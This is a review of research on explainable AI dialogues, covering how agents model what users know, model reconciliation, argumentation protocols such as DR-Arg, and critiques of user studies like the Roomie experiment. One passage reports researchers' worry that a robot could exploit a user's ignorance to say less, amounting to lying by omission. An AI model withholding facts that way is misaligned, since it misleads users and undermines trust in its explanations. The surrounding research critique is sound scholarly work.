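Dennis and Oren tested their rules by writing a Python program in which two software agents talk to each other, one of them acting as the "human" in the examples. Both run a SimpleBDI program, but they can receive different perceptions, so they may act differently. The system then compares the two lists of actions and can start a dialogue where they first differ. It can't make this comparison with a real user, because only the user knows what they expected, so the user has to notice the mismatch and raise it.

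The published examples are tidier than most, because Dennis and Oren say they chose them from a large number of generated dialogues for making intuitive sense. Even in these examples, the speakers name plans by printing their program code, since the work did not include turning the moves into ordinary language. The order of topics is also fixed, so a user who already suspects that the robot is wrong about the terrain has to ask about an action and then a plan before reaching that question.

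The rules also don't cover what happens after the participants find their disagreement. Neither side's trace changes during the dialogue, and neither side can take back a statement. A single dialogue may find only one difference. To find the next one, the participants are supposed to revise their beliefs and start again, but Dennis and Oren leave open how they should do this. After learning that the terrain was unsafe at time 15, the user would have to work out again everything the rover should have done since then.

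Real robots also need more than SimpleBDI offers. In languages such as Jason, one plan can contain a series of actions. Dennis and Oren show how to split such a plan into several single-action plans linked by placeholder beliefs. Suppose a kitchen robot plans to open the dishwasher and then load a cup. After the split, opening the door adds a placeholder belief, which the robot must hold before it can load the cup. If the user asks why it loaded the cup, the robot will reply that the placeholder was true, which only the programmer would understand. Dennis and Oren acknowledge that turning traces that contain these placeholders into meaningful dialogues would take considerable work.

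Winikoff and colleagues make a related criticism, that the approach relies on explanatory machinery that runs alongside the agent rather than drawing explanations directly from its execution. This is partly unfair, because the robot's answers do come from an execution trace. But for an agent written in another language, the trace would come from a translated version of its program. Their own system avoids the translation by recording which plans a Jason agent carried out, and when. When a user asks about an action, the system lists the goals, beliefs and preferences that contributed to it, each with a time. It doesn't compare this record with the user's account, so the user has to find the point of disagreement.

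The 2022 paper reports no test with users, although Dennis and Oren expected one to show a benefit. Dennis later worked on a version that people did try, described in *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems* by Xu, Collenette and colleagues. It adapted the dialogue to a program that applied rules to facts to give advice about Covid-19 restrictions. In this version, a belief could also come from reasoning about other beliefs, whereas in the original it could come only from a perception or a plan.

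In one example, the program advises a woman called Sarah to isolate, on the grounds that she has been in contact with someone who has Covid and that she has not taken a test. The user knows that Sarah has had a negative PCR result, and has a rule, which the program lacks, that anyone with such a result must have taken a test. Here the dialogue finds a fault in the program's knowledge rather than the user's.

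Xu and colleagues also made the conversation easier by having the program list possible follow-up questions after each answer, so users don't have to compose a formal move. However, if the user asks why the program does not believe something, it still responds by asking why the user does.

Twenty-four staff and students from a computer science department each worked through two of six scenarios. Of them, 83.3 per cent preferred the dialogue to a diagram of the program's reasoning, and 75 per cent found the dialogue easy. According to Xu (2023), in *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems*, the researchers had meant to judge the explanations partly by whether people could find the mismatch, but the published figures are people's opinions of the explanations. They show that computer scientists liked the dialogue better than a diagram, but not that it helped more of them find the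 cause of the disagreement.

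## How can an agent work out what its user does not know?

When a user asks "why?" without naming the foil, the agent has to work out what they expected instead. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy and psychology, reports that people are good at inferring the foil. Experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) suggest they do this by working out what the questioner probably expected beforehand. Language models gave different answers from people, so the researchers suggest chatbot users may have to state the foil themselves.

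*A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes two default guesses for an agent that can't tell what its user expected. The agent can assume that the user expected the action not to happen, or that the user expected whatever normally happens. Winikoff's method for BDI agents instead gives all the agent's reasons against every alternative it could have started with by choosing differently at some branch in its plans. If the alternative the user had in mind is among these, the answer will address it, but it may also include reasons that don't interest the user.

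The agent could also ask what the user expected. This would reveal the foil, but not always the knowledge gap behind it.

### Why is the cake on the patio?

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, describe a household robot that has helped its user bake a birthday cake. The icing has to stay cool until the party that evening, but the cake is too big for the fridge. Since it is cool outside, the robot puts the cake on the patio table in its container. The user asks why. "The cake has to stay cool" would be true but useless, because this user already knows that, though someone who knew different things might need a different answer.

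| What the user thinks | Where they expected the cake | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The cake fits in the fridge | The fridge | Hearing that it is too big |
| It is still as warm outside as on previous days | The hallway | Hearing that it is much cooler today |
| Food should not be stored outside | Somewhere indoors | A chance to correct the robot |

If the user says they expected the cake to be in the fridge, the robot can infer that they don't know the cake is too big to fit. But a user who says they expected it to be in the hallway could either think the patio is warm or object to storing food on the patio.

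Spillner and colleagues use the term *uncommon ground* for the knowledge and beliefs that the two sides do not share. They point out that the usual ways of choosing an explanation are based only on the agent's reasoning, which is the same whoever asks. The last step in that reasoning, that the robot needed an alternative to the fridge, does not mention the weather. The most specific rule concerns the size of the cake, so it helps only the first user in the table. The outdoor temperature strongly influenced the decision, but mentioning it helps only the second user.

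Spillner and colleagues therefore propose a robot that keeps four stores of information. It reasons with two of them, one holding facts about the current situation, such as the temperature on the patio, and the other holding general rules, such as where to keep food cool. The third describes the user, including their abilities, preferences and current activity, and the fourth records past conversations and how the user reacted. These last two provide evidence about which facts and rules the user shares. Spillner and colleagues show the strength of this evidence as stars.

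| Stars | For a fact | For a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The user told the robot | The user explicitly supported it |
| Two | The robot knows that the user perceived it | The user has followed it |
| One | The user has agreed with it before | The robot has used it and the user did not object |
| None | No evidence that the user knows it | No evidence that the user accepts it |

When the user asks "why?", the robot gives the part of its reasoning that has the fewest stars. In the example, the user has told the robot that the cake is for later, and knows how warm the kitchen is from having been there. Nothing suggests that the user knows the temperature outside, so the robot mentions it.

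Spillner and colleagues did not test this with users. They propose testing whether people can find the disagreement without asking repeated follow-up questions or hearing obvious information. They also acknowledge that users change their minds, that there may be more than one disagreement, and that several items may tie because none has any support. Such a tie is especially likely with a new robot, which has no history with its user and so no stars to compare.

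*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a related system built from language models. In one version, one model writes an explanation from the robot's records, and a second adjusts it to what the system has stored about the user's knowledge. If the system has stored nothing relevant, it gives the full explanation, which is a reasonable default for a new user.

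### One explanation for every possible user

The robot could also say, "The cake is too big for the fridge, and it's cool outside today." This would satisfy both users who lack a fact, without the robot having to know which one it is talking to. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a general method for finding such explanations. Ordinary model reconciliation starts from one user model, but in this method the agent starts from a set of possible user models and assumes that one of them is right. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes its plan optimal in all of them, which the researchers call a *conformant* explanation.

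The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the user models in which it works. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user doesn't know the cake is too big, a 30 per cent chance that they don't know it is cool outside, and a 10 per cent chance that they object to the patio. An explanation that mentions only the size has a robustness of 0.6, and adding the temperature raises it to 0.9. A conformant explanation must have a robustness of 1.

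The program avoids checking every possible model separately by building two extreme ones. In one, the task is as easy as any possible user could believe, and in the other, it is as hard as any could believe. If the plan is optimal in the easy model and still works in the hard one, it is optimal in every model in between. With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for searching them one by one.

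The resulting explanation may tell users things they already know. In one example, a rescue robot was unsure about four of its human commander's beliefs, which gave 16 possible models. The conformant explanation contained three corrections, one of which the commander already knew. The researchers warn that such redundancy can annoy people and reduce their trust.

They therefore also tried having the program ask the user questions. In one version, the program plans which questions to ask and chooses its corrections based on the answers. A faster version guesses what the user believes, finds an explanation that would work if the guesses were right, and then checks the guesses with the user. The table shows the published results summed over 15 test problems.

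| Method | Questions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation for all models | 0 | 56 |
| Plan the questions | 25 | 49 |
| Guess, then check | 40 | 41 |

Asking 25 questions avoided only seven corrections. That is worthwhile only if questions are much easier to answer than corrections are to take in. A program answered the questions in these tests, so the results can't show how people would feel about being asked.

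A question can also reveal the fact it asks about. For example, asking "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?" tells the user that it has. The researchers worry instead that a robot may use the answers to take advantage of what the user doesn't know and say less, which they think could amount to lying by omission.

### Learning from what users find odd

These methods require someone to describe the user's possible beliefs in the same formal terms as the agent's. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaces that description with a predictor learned from people's judgements. People hear various facts about how a robot works, then watch it and mark each step as expected or unexpected. A program learns to predict their answers from the step and the facts they have heard. When the robot explains something new, it looks for a set of facts that leaves few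 unexpected steps without taking too long to communicate.

The predictor doesn't represent why someone is puzzled, which is useful because the step that puzzles a user may not reveal what they have misunderstood. In the researchers' example, a warehouse robot sometimes goes to a station where it can recharge and where fragile boxes need an inspection. If a new employee marks a recharging trip as odd, telling them that the station charges batteries will not help if they think the battery is already full.

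The researchers recruited 45 people online to judge a robot that had a full battery but was carrying a fragile box. They excluded seven who found nothing odd before hearing an explanation. A decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of simple tests, scored 0.935 out of 1 on judgements it had not been trained on. It predicted that people would accept the robot's trip to the station after hearing only that fragile boxes need an inspection there, because they would infer that this box was fragile. Standard model reconciliation would have needed a longer explanation because it doesn't allow for such inferences.

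The score is less impressive if people expected most of the robot's steps, because a program that always answered "expected" would also score well. Excluding the people who saw nothing odd and giving everyone the same background information also made the remaining participants more alike. The method assumes that a new user resembles the people who supplied the judgements. It also doesn't require the facts to be true, so it could select false ones that are useful.

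The system in *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) groups users who need similar explanations into types, then works out a new user's type during the conversation. When the user marks a step as expected or unexpected, the system raises the probability of the types likely to give that answer. If it starts with the wrong type, its explanation may confuse the user, and that confusion steers it towards the right type. It can also withhold an explanation to see whether the user is surprised.

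Soni and colleagues compared this approach with conformant explanations in a study of 40 people. Each participant played one of five types of supervisor overseeing a rescue robot. Each type had its own mistaken beliefs, for example that refuelling was unnecessary and that driving through a puddle could break the robot. Half the participants received explanations that adapted to their answers, and the rest received conformant explanations, which were meant to work for all five types.

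| Average result | Adapted to the user | Meant for all five types |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 101 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.45 | 2.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The general explanations should have covered everyone's mistakes, yet they left more steps unexplained and people remembered less. This suggests that unnecessary facts may make the useful ones harder to notice or remember. But the study's design favored personalisation, because the system had learned from simulated users of the same five types and was never tested with anyone whose beliefs it had not been trained on.

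### Updating beliefs from what the user argues

Users who disagree often say why, which gives the agent more information than marking a step as unexpected. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes Persona, a system that uses the user's arguments to estimate what the user believes. Like the method in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), Persona starts by treating every possible user model as equally likely.

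In the cake example, suppose the robot is unsure whether the user believes three things: that the cake is too big for the fridge, that it is cool outside, and that storing food outside is acceptable. These beliefs have eight possible combinations, each with a starting probability of 12.5 per cent. The robot argues that the cake is too big and that it is cool outside, and the user rates their confidence in this argument.

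People's confidence ratings may not match the probabilities they have in mind, so Persona learns two numbers that describe how each person uses the scale. With the settings in one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a confidence of 0.6 becomes a probability of 67 per cent. The two combinations that agree with the robot's argument now share 67 per cent of the probability, and the other six share 33 per cent. The user then makes an argument, and the system assigns it a probability of 90 per cent. The last two columns of the table show the results for two different arguments.

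| The user believes that... | Start | After the robot's argument | User says it is warm outside | User says food shouldn't be outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cake is too big | 50% | 78% | 54% | 78% |
| It is cool outside | 50% | 78% | 10% | 78% |
| Storing food outside is acceptable | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

If the user says it is warm outside, the robot should talk about the temperature, but more facts about the weather are unlikely to help if the user objects to storing food outside. The user's remark about the weather also makes the robot less sure that they know the cake is too big for the fridge, although they said nothing about the fridge, because the robot combined the two claims in one argument and the user gave a single rating for both. Making one claim at a time would give clearer evidence.

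After each argument, Persona sets the probability of that argument to the user's latest figure, ignoring earlier ones. The estimate therefore updates when users change their minds, but one careless rating can override several careful ones.

Tang and colleagues analysed conversations with 184 people about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each round, an AI assistant made an argument, and the participant rated it, chose one of three counterarguments, and then ranked four views of the venue. Persona predicted these rankings better than two earlier methods for tracking beliefs during an argument. It also did better than a simpler version that did not learn how each person uses the rating scale, but the difference was not significant in round five (*p* = 0.43), as it had been in rounds two to four. The two versions were about equally good at estimating which arguments people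 believed (*p* = 0.57), so this personal adjustment may add little.

A user's choice from a list is much easier to interpret than free-form speech. For Persona, Tang and colleagues assumed that the user and the agent share a logical language, and left the translation from ordinary sentences for later work. They also analyzed only past conversations, so the study doesn't show that better estimates lead to better explanations.

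Even with an accurate estimate of what the user knows, the agent has to choose what to say. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, look for an explanation that makes the agent's conclusion more probable to the user while conflicting as little as possible with what the user probably believes. They tested how well their algorithms computed such explanations but did not test how people responded to them.

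### Can language models recognize a mistaken belief?

Language models can interpret ordinary sentences, so they could avoid the need for a shared logical language. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models can infer a user's mistaken belief from a request. In one example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module and asks an agent to reinstall a package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. If the agent simply follows the request, the user will see the same error again.

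The benchmark contains 390 cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. A language model wrote the cases from existing datasets and gave each user a mistaken belief. Another model scored the answers out of 100 against checklists. The table gives averages across the four subjects. "Belief" measures how well a model identified the user's mistake, and "solution" measures how well it solved the real problem. In every column except "asked directly", the models had instructions to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in the solution.

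| Model | Belief, request only | Belief, after 10 turns | Solution, asked directly | Solution, beliefs considered | Solution, beliefs considered, after 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 69 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 68 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58 | 66 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 | 67 | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 42 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
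| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26 | 37 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Given the request alone, the four best models met only 50 to 58 per cent of the belief criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol met 68 per cent for culture and 66 per cent for software, but 42 per cent for preferences and 43 per cent for education. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mistakes about preferences and education depend more on the individual, whereas a model can recognize many mistakes about software from general knowledge.

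Telling the models to consider the user's beliefs improved every model's average solution score. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37 when told to consider the user's beliefs and 26 when told to think step by step with no mention of beliefs. So a model may be able to infer a user's mistake but fail to use that inference when it answers.

Ten turns of conversation helped even more, but GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score rose by 31 points and its belief score by only 14. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning about the problem rather than the user.

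Every case in BASIS contains a mistaken user, so the benchmark does not penalise an agent that always suspects its user of being wrong. In real use, such an agent would often question people who were right. The main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested, although its scores agreed with human ratings 83 to 87 per cent of the time in a sample of 300. The benchmark left out stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents may now do better than those tested.

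Ruan and colleagues also examined 100 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. In 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete or incorrect, and annotators traced 42 of these problems to the user's limited view of the project or to their preferences and assumptions. The agent recognized the problem and dealt with it in only nine of the 47 sessions. In 22 it followed the instruction literally, and in 16 it asked for clarification without questioning the mistaken idea behind the request. The researchers chose only sessions with more than eight turns, which probably included more misunderstandings than shorter ones, so the rate of flawed instructions across all sessions may be below 47 per cent.

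### What does a wrong guess cost?

An agent that misjudges what its user knows can repeat something the user already knows or leave out a fact the user needs. As with the decision to interrupt, a fact is worth including only if the likely harm from leaving it out outweighs the burden of hearing it. The results from Soni and colleagues suggest that this burden includes more than lost time.

A wrong guess about what a user knows or believes can be worse than no guess. When Ruan and colleagues gave models descriptions of beliefs and backgrounds taken from other users' cases, the models' solutions scored lower on average than those of models given no description. Correct descriptions generally improved the scores. An agent with only weak evidence about its user may therefore do better to ask a question or give a general explanation.

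Leaving out the important fact does less harm if the user objects, but some users won't. Suppose the robot says only that the cake is too big for the fridge. A user who already knew that and thinks it is warm outside may decide the robot has made a mistake and move the cake into the hallway, where the icing melts.

Silence can also mislead the robot about what its user accepts. Under Spillner and colleagues' scheme, a rule gains a star when the robot uses it and the user doesn't disagree. If a user dislikes having food on the patio but says nothing, the robot would become more confident that they accept it and less likely to mention that rule next time. The robot could reduce this risk by giving a star only when the user shows agreement, for example by putting food on the patio themselves.

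## Do people understand more when they can question and object?

A user who can reply can ask for a fact the agent left out, but researchers still have to show that people understand more after a dialogue.

When people explain things to each other, they rarely stop after one question and one answer. For *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each passage by its function, such as asking a why-question or making a counterargument, and worked out a protocol from the order of the labels.

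In this protocol, the listener can start the dialogue by asking a question, or the explainer can start it unprompted. The explainer can ask what a question means before answering it. After hearing an explanation, the listener can say that they have understood, ask a follow-up question or start an argument. The argument is a smaller dialogue inside the explanation, in which each side can accept a point, counter it or explain further. The explanation resumes when the argument ends. One explanation can contain several arguments.

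Arguments were common when people explained things to each other, except on Reddit, but they were rare in the chatbot conversations. The chatbots date from 2019 or earlier, so this may reflect the chatbots' limits more than what their users wanted.

Madumal and colleagues then tried the protocol on 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a computer game in which players compete to build railway routes. Software predicted the opponent's next moves, partly from where the opponent was looking, and a hidden researcher put the predictions into words. In one exchange, the player asked whether the opponent was heading for Pittsburgh, and the "agent" described a path from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The agent agreed and added that the opponent was now looking there.

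Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players did two things at once, such as asking a question and starting an argument before getting an answer. The hidden researcher had instructions to follow the protocol, so only the players could break it. The protocol therefore allowed most of what players wanted to say. The experiment did not measure whether they understood the predictions better.

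### How can an agent tell that its user has understood?

In five of the six types of dialogue that Madumal and colleagues studied, the dialogue most often ended with an explanation and no reply from the listener. The philosopher Douglas Walton had proposed that explanations end with an examination, in which the explainer checks what the listener has learned. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts, where listeners at most said that they had understood.

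Arioua and Croitoru's *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (2015) turns an earlier version of Walton's model into precise rules. Their system keeps a list of statements that the user does not yet understand. A statement goes on the list when the user asks for an explanation of it, and comes off when the user reports having understood it. To prevent circular explanations, the agent can't explain one statement with another that is still on the list. The dialogue counts as a success if the list is empty at the end.

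Arioua and Croitoru admit that an empty list can't prove that the user has understood. A user can clear the list by saying "I see" out of politeness. The rules also don't let users take back an "I see" if they later realise they were mistaken. Anything the user never thought to ask about doesn't go on the list.

### A dialogue with four moves

*DR-HAI* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a dialogue with four moves for agents that start with no user model. A revised version from 2024 calls the system DR-Arg, where "DR" stands for dialectical reconciliation, meaning model reconciliation through argument. Each side has a set of logical statements. An argument is a small group of these statements that together imply a conclusion, and a counterargument is an argument that contradicts part of another argument.

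| Move | Who can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The user | To open the dialogue, or to ask about a reason the agent has given |
| Support | The agent | To answer a query with an argument it hasn't used before |
| Refute | Either | To give a new counterargument to something the other has said |
| Understand | Either | When no other move is possible |

In DR-Arg, only the user can ask questions. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue for BDI agents, the agent may respond to a question by asking the user to justify what they expected. DR-Arg's users don't have to do this, but its agent can't ask them what they expected.

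The 2024 paper illustrates the rules with a nine-move exchange in which letters stand for the statements. The same exchange could be about a robot lawnmower. The user asks why the mower is staying in the shed. The mower answers that it has been raining since dawn and that it can't cut wet grass. The user objects that the garden party is today, so the lawn needs mowing. The mower replies that the party is tomorrow, and the user asks how it knows. The mower says that Sam, the host, sent a message this morning.

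The user can now object that Sam can't have sent a message, because Sam's satellite internet doesn't work in the rain and the mower has just said that it has been raining since dawn. DR-Arg allows this because each side can build arguments from what the other has said. The mower has no counterargument, so it makes the "understand" move. The user has nothing to add and does the same, which ends the dialogue.

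### Understanding without agreement

The user in this exchange probably still thinks that the mower is wrong about the party. Vasileiou and colleagues do not consider this a failure, because the user now knows why the mower stayed in the shed. In a persuasion dialogue, the mower would have to make the user accept its decision, but DR-Arg is meant only to show the user the decision from the agent's perspective, even if the agent is mistaken. In the 2023 version, the closing move was called "agree-to-disagree".

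This is a sensible aim for an agent that may be wrong, since a user who has followed its reasoning can more easily find the error. But the name "understand" is too strong, because users make this move when they have run out of questions and objections, whether or not they have followed the answers.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every DR-Arg dialogue ends, because each side has a limited number of arguments, can't repeat them and can always fall back on "understand". They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds in a technical sense. After the dialogue, the system adds the agent's arguments to the user's statements and deletes as few of the user's own statements as it can to remove any contradictions. The dialogue is successful if the result implies the decision the user asked about.

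This definition guarantees success before the dialogue starts, because the agent always has an argument for its decision and the user always adopts it. In the published version of the mower example, the update deletes the statements that correspond to "the party is today" and to the rule about Sam's internet. The user therefore "understands" by losing an objection that the mower could not answer. The mower's first reply, about the rain and the wet grass, would have satisfied the definition by itself, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a dialogue to a single-shot explanation.

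Vasileiou and colleagues have a defence, because they define the user's statements as what the user thinks the agent knows, and people should readily accept an agent's word about what it knows. On this reading, the user learns only that the mower believes Sam sent a message. But the user's objections come from the same set of statements, and someone who says that Sam's internet fails in the rain is talking about Sam, not about the mower's beliefs. The system would need separate sets for what the user believes and what the user thinks the agent believes.

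### What the simulations measured

To compare DR-Arg with single-shot explanations, Vasileiou and colleagues had pairs of programs explain things to each other and measured how similar their statements became. If U and A are the statements of the user and the agent, and U′ and A′ are the simple facts that follow from them, the measure is the average of two fractions:

2 × |U ∩ A| / (|U| + |A|)  and  2 × |U′ ∩ A′| / (|U′| + |A′|)

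Each fraction is 0 when the two sides have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. In the nine-move example, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.90, compared with a reported 0.50 after a single-shot explanation (the formula gives 0.56). After either explanation, the user can work out why the mower stayed in. The dialogue scores higher because by the end the mower has told the user all seven statements it started with, and a printout of everything it knew would have scored just as well.

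The simulations covered 16 sizes of knowledge base, from 200 to 800,000 statements, and four levels of conflict between the two sides. The dialogue outperformed single-shot explanations in 62 of the 64 combinations in the paper's table, although Vasileiou and colleagues write that it "consistently outperformed" them. The selection below includes both exceptions.

| Statements | Conflict level | Moves in the dialogue | Gain from the dialogue | Gain from a single-shot explanation |
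|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 21 | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.53% | **0.83%** |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.10% | **0.75%** |
| 80,000 | 0.8 | 155 | 39.3% | 19.5% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 556 | 67.6% | 37.8% |

In both exceptions the dialogue was short, so the agent passed on little information. The biggest gains came from dialogues with hundreds of moves, which no human user would sit through. The simulated user also adopted every statement it received and forgot none. Unsurprisingly, longer exchanges therefore transferred more statements, but the simulations don't show what a person would learn from them.

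### Roomie and the expired licence

Vasileiou and colleagues also tested the idea on 97 people, all with at least an undergraduate education. Participants read about a new household robot called Roomie that says it is disconnected from the internet, but the app shows it is connected. The cable is secure, and a flashing light suggests that the internet port is in use. Everyone began with the question "Why are you disconnected?"

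One group received a single-shot explanation, computed on the assumption that they knew the information in the introduction. The other group could respond to Roomie's answers by choosing from four ready-made questions, which served as counterarguments, and could stop whenever they liked. Everyone then took a test of four multiple-choice questions and rated their satisfaction. The last row of the table shows the expected score from random guessing.

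| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Random guessing | – | 1.00 | – |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, and 2.60 is far above the guessing rate, so people did learn from the dialogue. The single-shot group's average of 0.30 is strangely low, because each question had four options and guessing would have averaged 1.0. That group gave only about 15 correct answers out of 196, when guessing would have produced 49, and bad luck can't plausibly explain a shortfall that large.

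The wording of the test probably explains part of this result. One question asks why there was a flashing light next to the internet port. The correct answer is that the battery was low, but one wrong option is "Internet port was in use", which the introduction had suggested. Another question asks why the app said that Roomie was connected, and the wrong options include that Roomie was connected and that the cables were secure. Someone who relied on the introduction would be drawn to these wrong answers. The dialogue group could learn otherwise by asking further questions, but Roomie may never have told the single-shot group the facts they were tested on.

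Even so, the single-shot explanation seems to have failed to explain what it was meant to explain. The test asks why Roomie had no internet connection, which is almost the same question everyone had asked Roomie. The single-shot group's average score was 0.30, so at most about 30 per cent of them can have answered it correctly. The study therefore compares a dialogue with a single message that didn't work for most people, and a clearer message might have done much better.

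Vasileiou and colleagues cite the high scores of people who asked more than one question as evidence that deeper dialogue brings more understanding. Because these people chose to continue, their scores may partly reflect motivation. Participants could earn up to $2 for correct answers, and those who cared most about the bonus, or were most interested in the puzzle, would probably have asked more questions and also taken more care over the test. The other subgroup has only 11 people, and their average score of 1.18 is close to what guessing would produce.

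The satisfaction scores have a problem too, because one of the statements people rated was that they would have liked to ask more questions. The single-shot group could not ask any, so their ratings partly reflect the experiment's design.

### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

A fairer version of the Roomie study would add a group that reads one message mentioning the hardware lock, the expired licence, the low battery and the outdated app. If this group scored as well as the dialogue group, the benefit would have come from the facts, not the conversation. The researchers could test whether choosing one's own questions helps by pairing each reader with someone from the dialogue group and showing the reader the answers that person received, in the same order. They could also randomly assign how many questions each person may ask, so that keen participants don't all end up in the same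 group.

Improving the design of a fixed explanation can help people understand more than making it interactive does. *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026) compared three timelines of a cancer treatment, with 112 participants. People answered 87 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly with a redesigned static timeline, 82 per cent with the original and 81 per cent with an interactive prototype. Clicking on a timeline differs from arguing with a robot, so the result may not apply to explanation dialogues.

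The order of the conditions can also mislead. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read fixed summaries of research papers and used interactive ones written by a language model. Because everyone read the fixed summaries first and different people read about different papers, any improvement could come partly from practice or from an easier paper. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) is better designed to show what helps. It randomly assigns people to a plain explanation, one that also states which questions it can't answer, or one that states this and then offers a further explanation to fill the gap.

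A test of understanding should also require more than repeating what the agent said. A Roomie user might have to predict what will happen if they renew the licence but leave the battery uncharged. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), participants predict the output of a trained prediction program before and after a dialogue about it, and the change in their accuracy shows how much they have learned. The paper notes that researchers more often ask whether users are satisfied, especially when the explanation is a dialogue. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise have to use explanations to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers.

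### Planning a family's day in conversation

Language models have made it much easier to build systems that people can question in their own words. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested one on a scheduling problem. A parent and two children have 19 activities to choose from in one day, each worth one to three points, but can't fit them all in, partly because only the parent can drive. Participants chose which activities the schedule had to include, and a planning program tried to build one around those choices. Participants had 15 minutes to collect as many points as possible.

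When a choice of activities didn't work, participants could ask why. A separate program looked for conflicts, which are sets of activities that can't all fit in the schedule but would fit if any one were dropped. In a simplified example, taking the children to a match clashes with cooking dinner, so a user who asks how to find time to cook is told to cancel the match. The full problem had 224 such conflicts. The best schedule was worth 27 points and left out six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, worth three points.

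The researchers randomly assigned the 131 participants to two groups. One group picked questions from a menu and got answers in a fixed format that listed every conflict. The other used a chat window, where they could type questions or click suggested ones. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question for the conflict-finding program and put the program's results into ordinary sentences. The researchers did not check how accurately the model summarised the conflicts.

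| Average result | Chat (66 people) | Menu (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Minutes spent | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Correlation between questions asked and score | 0.33 | −0.16 |

The two groups' scores were almost the same. Ten people in the chat group and nine in the menu group found the best schedule. Given how much the scores varied, the true difference could be anything from about 1.2 points in favor of the menu to 1.8 points in favor of the chat. Fouilhé and colleagues report evidence of "better performance" with the chat, but the clearest evidence is that chat users gave significantly higher ratings on the two questions about how much the explanations had helped them.

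The chat group asked half as many questions, but their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 separate checks on average. One popular suggestion, asking whether any other activities would fit, made the program check every remaining activity at once. The chat therefore gave people more information for less effort, but they did not build significantly better schedules with it.

In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the chat is particularly useful to people who engage with it. Another possible explanation, as in the Roomie study, is that the keenest participants both asked more questions and worked harder on the schedule. Keenness alone doesn't explain why the menu group showed no such link, but people who ask dozens of questions through a menu may be stuck. The difference between the two groups' correlations is also uncertain, because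 it is statistically significant for the correlations in the table but not for rank correlations, which give less weight to a few people who asked a very large number of questions.

This experiment can't show whether dialogue is better than a single-shot explanation, because both groups could ask as many questions as they liked. *SimXAI* (2026), which has 30 people compare two conversational agents, has the same limitation. Participants in this experiment also couldn't object in the way DR-Arg allows. They could ask why the match and dinner clashed, but not tell the planner that a neighbour had offered to drive. The score also measures how well people solved the problem, which is only indirect evidence of understanding. The screen showed them their best score so far and the maximum, so they could improve by trial and error.

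Many participants hardly used the chance to have a conversation. Half the chats ended after one question and one answer, and about 62 per cent of the questions were suggestions people clicked on. Fouilhé and colleagues had added the suggestions after a pilot study in which people struggled to think of anything to ask.

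## What if the agent is the one that should change?

Participants in the family scheduling experiment could question the planner but not correct it. Model reconciliation is similarly limited because it changes only the user's model. Yet in the uncommon ground between a user and an agent, either may be mistaken.

Suppose an exercise app recommends a run and its user objects. The objection may sound the same in three different cases. The user may not know that the app is suggesting hard exercise because their latest blood pressure reading was high, and an explanation may be enough. The app may be relying on this morning's forecast of dry weather when it is now raining, and then someone has to correct the app. Or both may have the facts right, but the user would rather rest while the app gives priority to fitness.

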